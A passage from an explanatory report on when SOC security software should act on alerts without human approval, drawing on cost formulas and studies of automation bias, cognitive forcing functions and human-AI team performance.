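A response can do harm even when nobody is attacking, so the SOC has to weigh two kinds of damage. Let D be the damage from a wrong action before someone reverses it, and W the extra loss if a real attack continues while the software waits for approval. Acting at once costs (1 − p)D on average. Waiting for an approver who is always right costs pW. Acting at once is therefore cheaper if:

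p > D ÷ (D + W)

The amounts in the table are invented, but they show how much the answer varies.

| Action | D | W | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one login session | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Disable one employee's account | $200 | $5,000 | 3.8% |
| Disable 500 accounts with the same pattern | $100,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| Isolate a payment server | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

D is small when an action can be undone. The Leeds accountant can log in again if software wrongly ends her session. But if it wrongly deletes files that have no backup, she loses them permanently, so software should hardly ever take that step without a person's approval.

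W depends on how fast the attacker moves compared with the approver. CrowdStrike reported that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they compromised to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. An approver who answers within 20 minutes would be in time for the average intruder but not for the fastest. CrowdStrike sells rapid response, so it benefits from alarming figures, but approval can't stop every attack in time.

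The number of systems matters because one flaw can trigger the same wrong action everywhere, as a faulty McAfee update did in 2010. A SOC could let software isolate up to five computers an hour and require a person's approval for more. This limit would also restrict an attacker who fakes intrusions to get employees locked out.

### When does approval become a formality?

Requiring approval before each action makes the software wait. Under supervision, the software acts and a person can interrupt or reverse it. Supervision is better for fast attacks and reversible actions, provided the supervisor learns of mistakes in time. When the software wrongly disables an account, the supervisor usually finds out because the owner complains. A closed alert prompts no such complaint, so a SOC that doesn't sample closures isn't supervising them. It could at least make closures provisional, for example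 by reopening an alert if another one about the same account arrives within 30 days.

Approval is a formality when the approver accepts wrong requests about as often as right ones. Let k be the share of wrong actions that she would refuse. The threshold for acting at once becomes:

p > kD ÷ (kD + W)

Analysts in Bono's trial rejected only 46% of the agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts. At k = 0.46, the threshold for the payment server falls from 71% to 53%. With $50,000 at stake, the SOC should find a better approver rather than let software isolate the server at 53% confidence. For the employee's account, the threshold falls from 3.8% to 1.8%, and a weak approval step is probably not worth the delay. The analysts also rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts, which the formula does not account for.

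Lack of time is one reason analysts approve requests without properly checking them. An analyst with 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can properly check fewer than half. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure also made pathologists rely more on the AI's estimate. An analyst's approval is an even weaker check if she sees only the agent's summary.

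A SOC can test its approvers by planting incorrect requests among the real ones. If they approve 95% of correct requests and 90% of incorrect ones, the approval step does little more than record who approved the action.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to get more independent judgment is to make people decide before they see the system's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make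 people think.

| Result | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong but didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. That could be worthwhile in triage, where wrongly trusting a "harmless" verdict might cost $200,000 and needlessly doubting a correct one costs $20. But people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short delay.

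Professionals who decide first may ignore the AI afterwards. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, which amounted to about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI.

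Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On the findings with the clearest answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other radiologists. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who decided first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%. With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. Deciding first didn't noticeably lengthen the task.

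Later evidence is mixed. Kokje et al. (2026) found in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that delaying advice or showing it selectively reduced over-reliance but also led people to disregard correct advice more often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 participants. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing methods have sometimes made automation bias worse.

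The main drawback for triage is that an analyst who has to reach her own verdict first does the whole investigation, so the AI saves her little time. Deciding first therefore makes sense for a sample of alerts or for actions that are hard to reverse. The radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers also suggests that the SOC would do better to escalate an alert whenever either the analyst or the software classifies it as an attack than to ask the analyst to reconsider.

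### Does showing the AI's confidence help?

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a calibrated probability together with a recommendation based on costs. They would escalate an alert if its probability is at least:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With $20 and $200,000, this is 1 in 10,001, which differs very slightly from the threshold above because their formula includes no cost for escalating a real attack. They instead assume a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

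Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on recorded network traffic with two classifiers. With the better one, a random forest, misses fell from 27,400 to 77, and false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. Their method escalated alerts above 9.1%, while the rule they compared it with escalated alerts above 50%, so the lower threshold probably explains most of the improvement. Under the same weighting of errors, escalating every record unread would also have beaten the 50% rule. It would have produced no misses and at most 56,000 false alarms, the number of harmless records in the larger part of the dataset, while the rule's weighted error total was 286,034. Chowdhury and Tanvir also escalate "uncertain" alerts between 45% and 55%, but this can't have changed any decision, since all those alerts are already above 9.1%.

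The simulation involved no analysts. It represented people misled by uncalibrated confidence with an assumed rule of escalating only above 70%. It therefore shows why software should use a sensible threshold, but not how a person responds to a confidence score on the screen.

Experiments with people are less encouraging. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and it did no better than a plain explanation. Bono told his analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of their emails. That average didn't show which verdicts were wrong, and the analysts still accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

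Explanations may help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. This supports the earlier suggestion to link to the relevant log entry. Calibrated probabilities are still useful for deciding which alerts an analyst should see.

### Second systems, varied work and manual practice

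A second automated system can be worth having even if it shares most of the first system's errors, because it is so cheap. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert and escalated 1.2% of harmless ones. At $20 per false alarm, a similar system would cost about 35 cents per closed alert (0.11 + 0.012 × 20). Suppose it catches only a fifth of the first system's misses. It pays for itself if:

p > 0.35 ÷ (0.2 × 200,000), or about 1 in 114,000

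A human reviewer who catches half the misses is worth her cost only when the miss rate is above 1 in 5,000. The SOC could therefore run the second system on nearly everything and save its analysts for the doubtful cases. But the one-fifth figure is an assumption. If both systems have learned to treat an alert as harmless when someone has approved the activity by phone, the second will catch none of the misses this causes, so the SOC should use seeded tests to measure how often both systems miss the same attacks.

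Good evidence from another field supports varying the workload. In a 1993 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation alternated between two levels of reliability caught far more of its failures than people whose automation had constant reliability. A SOC should not make its software worse to keep analysts alert, but it could switch the software off for part of the queue at irregular times. Nobody seems to have tested whether that makes analysts better at catching wrong closures. A SOC that already struggles with its queue would also have to find time for the extra alerts.

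Regular manual practice plausibly protects analysts against losing skill, but no experiment shows how much they need. A small amount is practical, since investigating 1% of 3,000 daily alerts without AI, at five minutes each, would take a SOC's analysts 2.5 hours a day in total. If the software records its own verdicts on those alerts without showing them, the SOC can also test it by comparing its verdicts with the analysts'. This combination of practice and testing is a better use of the time than rereading the software's summaries. The sample would contain very few real attacks, so the SOC would need to add some test attacks.

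### Do people and AI perform better together?

The largest body of evidence suggests that a person with AI usually does better than the person alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative g means the combination did worse.

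| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

In one of the studies, people and AI together outperformed either alone on the task where people were more accurate than the AI, but not on the task where they were less accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference.

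The 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, which gave some reason to think the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later update on generative AI, found the same pattern as the original. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allow this comparison). Without outlying experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so some errors probably remain.

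These results don't prove that a SOC should remove its analysts. Picking the better performer after each experiment sets a higher standard for comparison, because that performer may have won partly by luck. A SOC also doesn't know in advance whether its software or its analysts are better at a given type of alert. And an average score can hide a reduction in misses that is worth many extra false alarms.

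The evidence counts against one common arrangement, in which the AI makes a complete decision and a person then makes the same decision again. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways, but it fits the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which the AI decided how many radiologists should read each X-ray. Banstola and colleagues' Companion only partly divided the work, since it gathered the evidence for the analyst but also drafted her verdict.

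### The cases for and against full automation

The best argument for full automation is that many alerts would otherwise get no review. Suppose analysts have time for half the alerts and miss 12% of the attack-related ones they review, while software reviews everything and misses 20%. If attacks are spread evenly across reviewed and unreviewed alerts, the analysts miss 56% of the attack-related alerts overall (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5), so the software misses far fewer even though it does worse on the alerts analysts have time to review.

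The result depends on which alerts the analysts skip. If they choose well and the skipped half contains only a tenth of the attacks, they miss 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1, or about 21%, and the software has almost no advantage. Sceptics of automation tend to assume something like this case, and supporters something like the earlier case. A SOC can find out which is closer to its own situation by investigating a sample of the alerts it normally ignores, with extra attention to the types most likely to hide an attack.

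The second argument for automation is speed. It is a strong argument for ending sessions automatically, because an attacker who needs 51 seconds to reach another computer leaves no time for a person to approve the decision. Closing alerts is less urgent, so the argument is weak there: a harmless alert can stay open until morning without making any attack worse. Speed does justify automatic triage of alerts that might need an urgent response.

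The case for keeping people in decisions depends on what they add after the software has decided. Bono's analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, all of which would be missed without human review. People also know things that aren't logged, such as which student is running a harmless tunnel. But if analysts share the software's blind spots, or have only 2.4 minutes per alert, they may add very little. The two sides could settle much of this disagreement by measuring c on their own alerts, with the software's verdict visible and under the usual time pressure.

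Supporters and sceptics of automation also disagree about how well anyone can know the software's miss rate. A supporter may trust a 3% rate from a benchmark, while a sceptic will point out that attackers look for the attacks the software misses. Testing many types of attack can reduce this disagreement but can't end it, because nobody can test an attack that no one has thought of.

Measurements won't settle who should be responsible for automated decisions. Some people think a person should decide whether to lock a colleague out of her work, even if software would make fewer mistakes. That is a reasonable view about how an employer should treat people, but it doesn't require someone to approve every action. A named manager can be responsible for the policy that lets the software act, and the colleague can have a quick way to reach someone who can undo the lockout.
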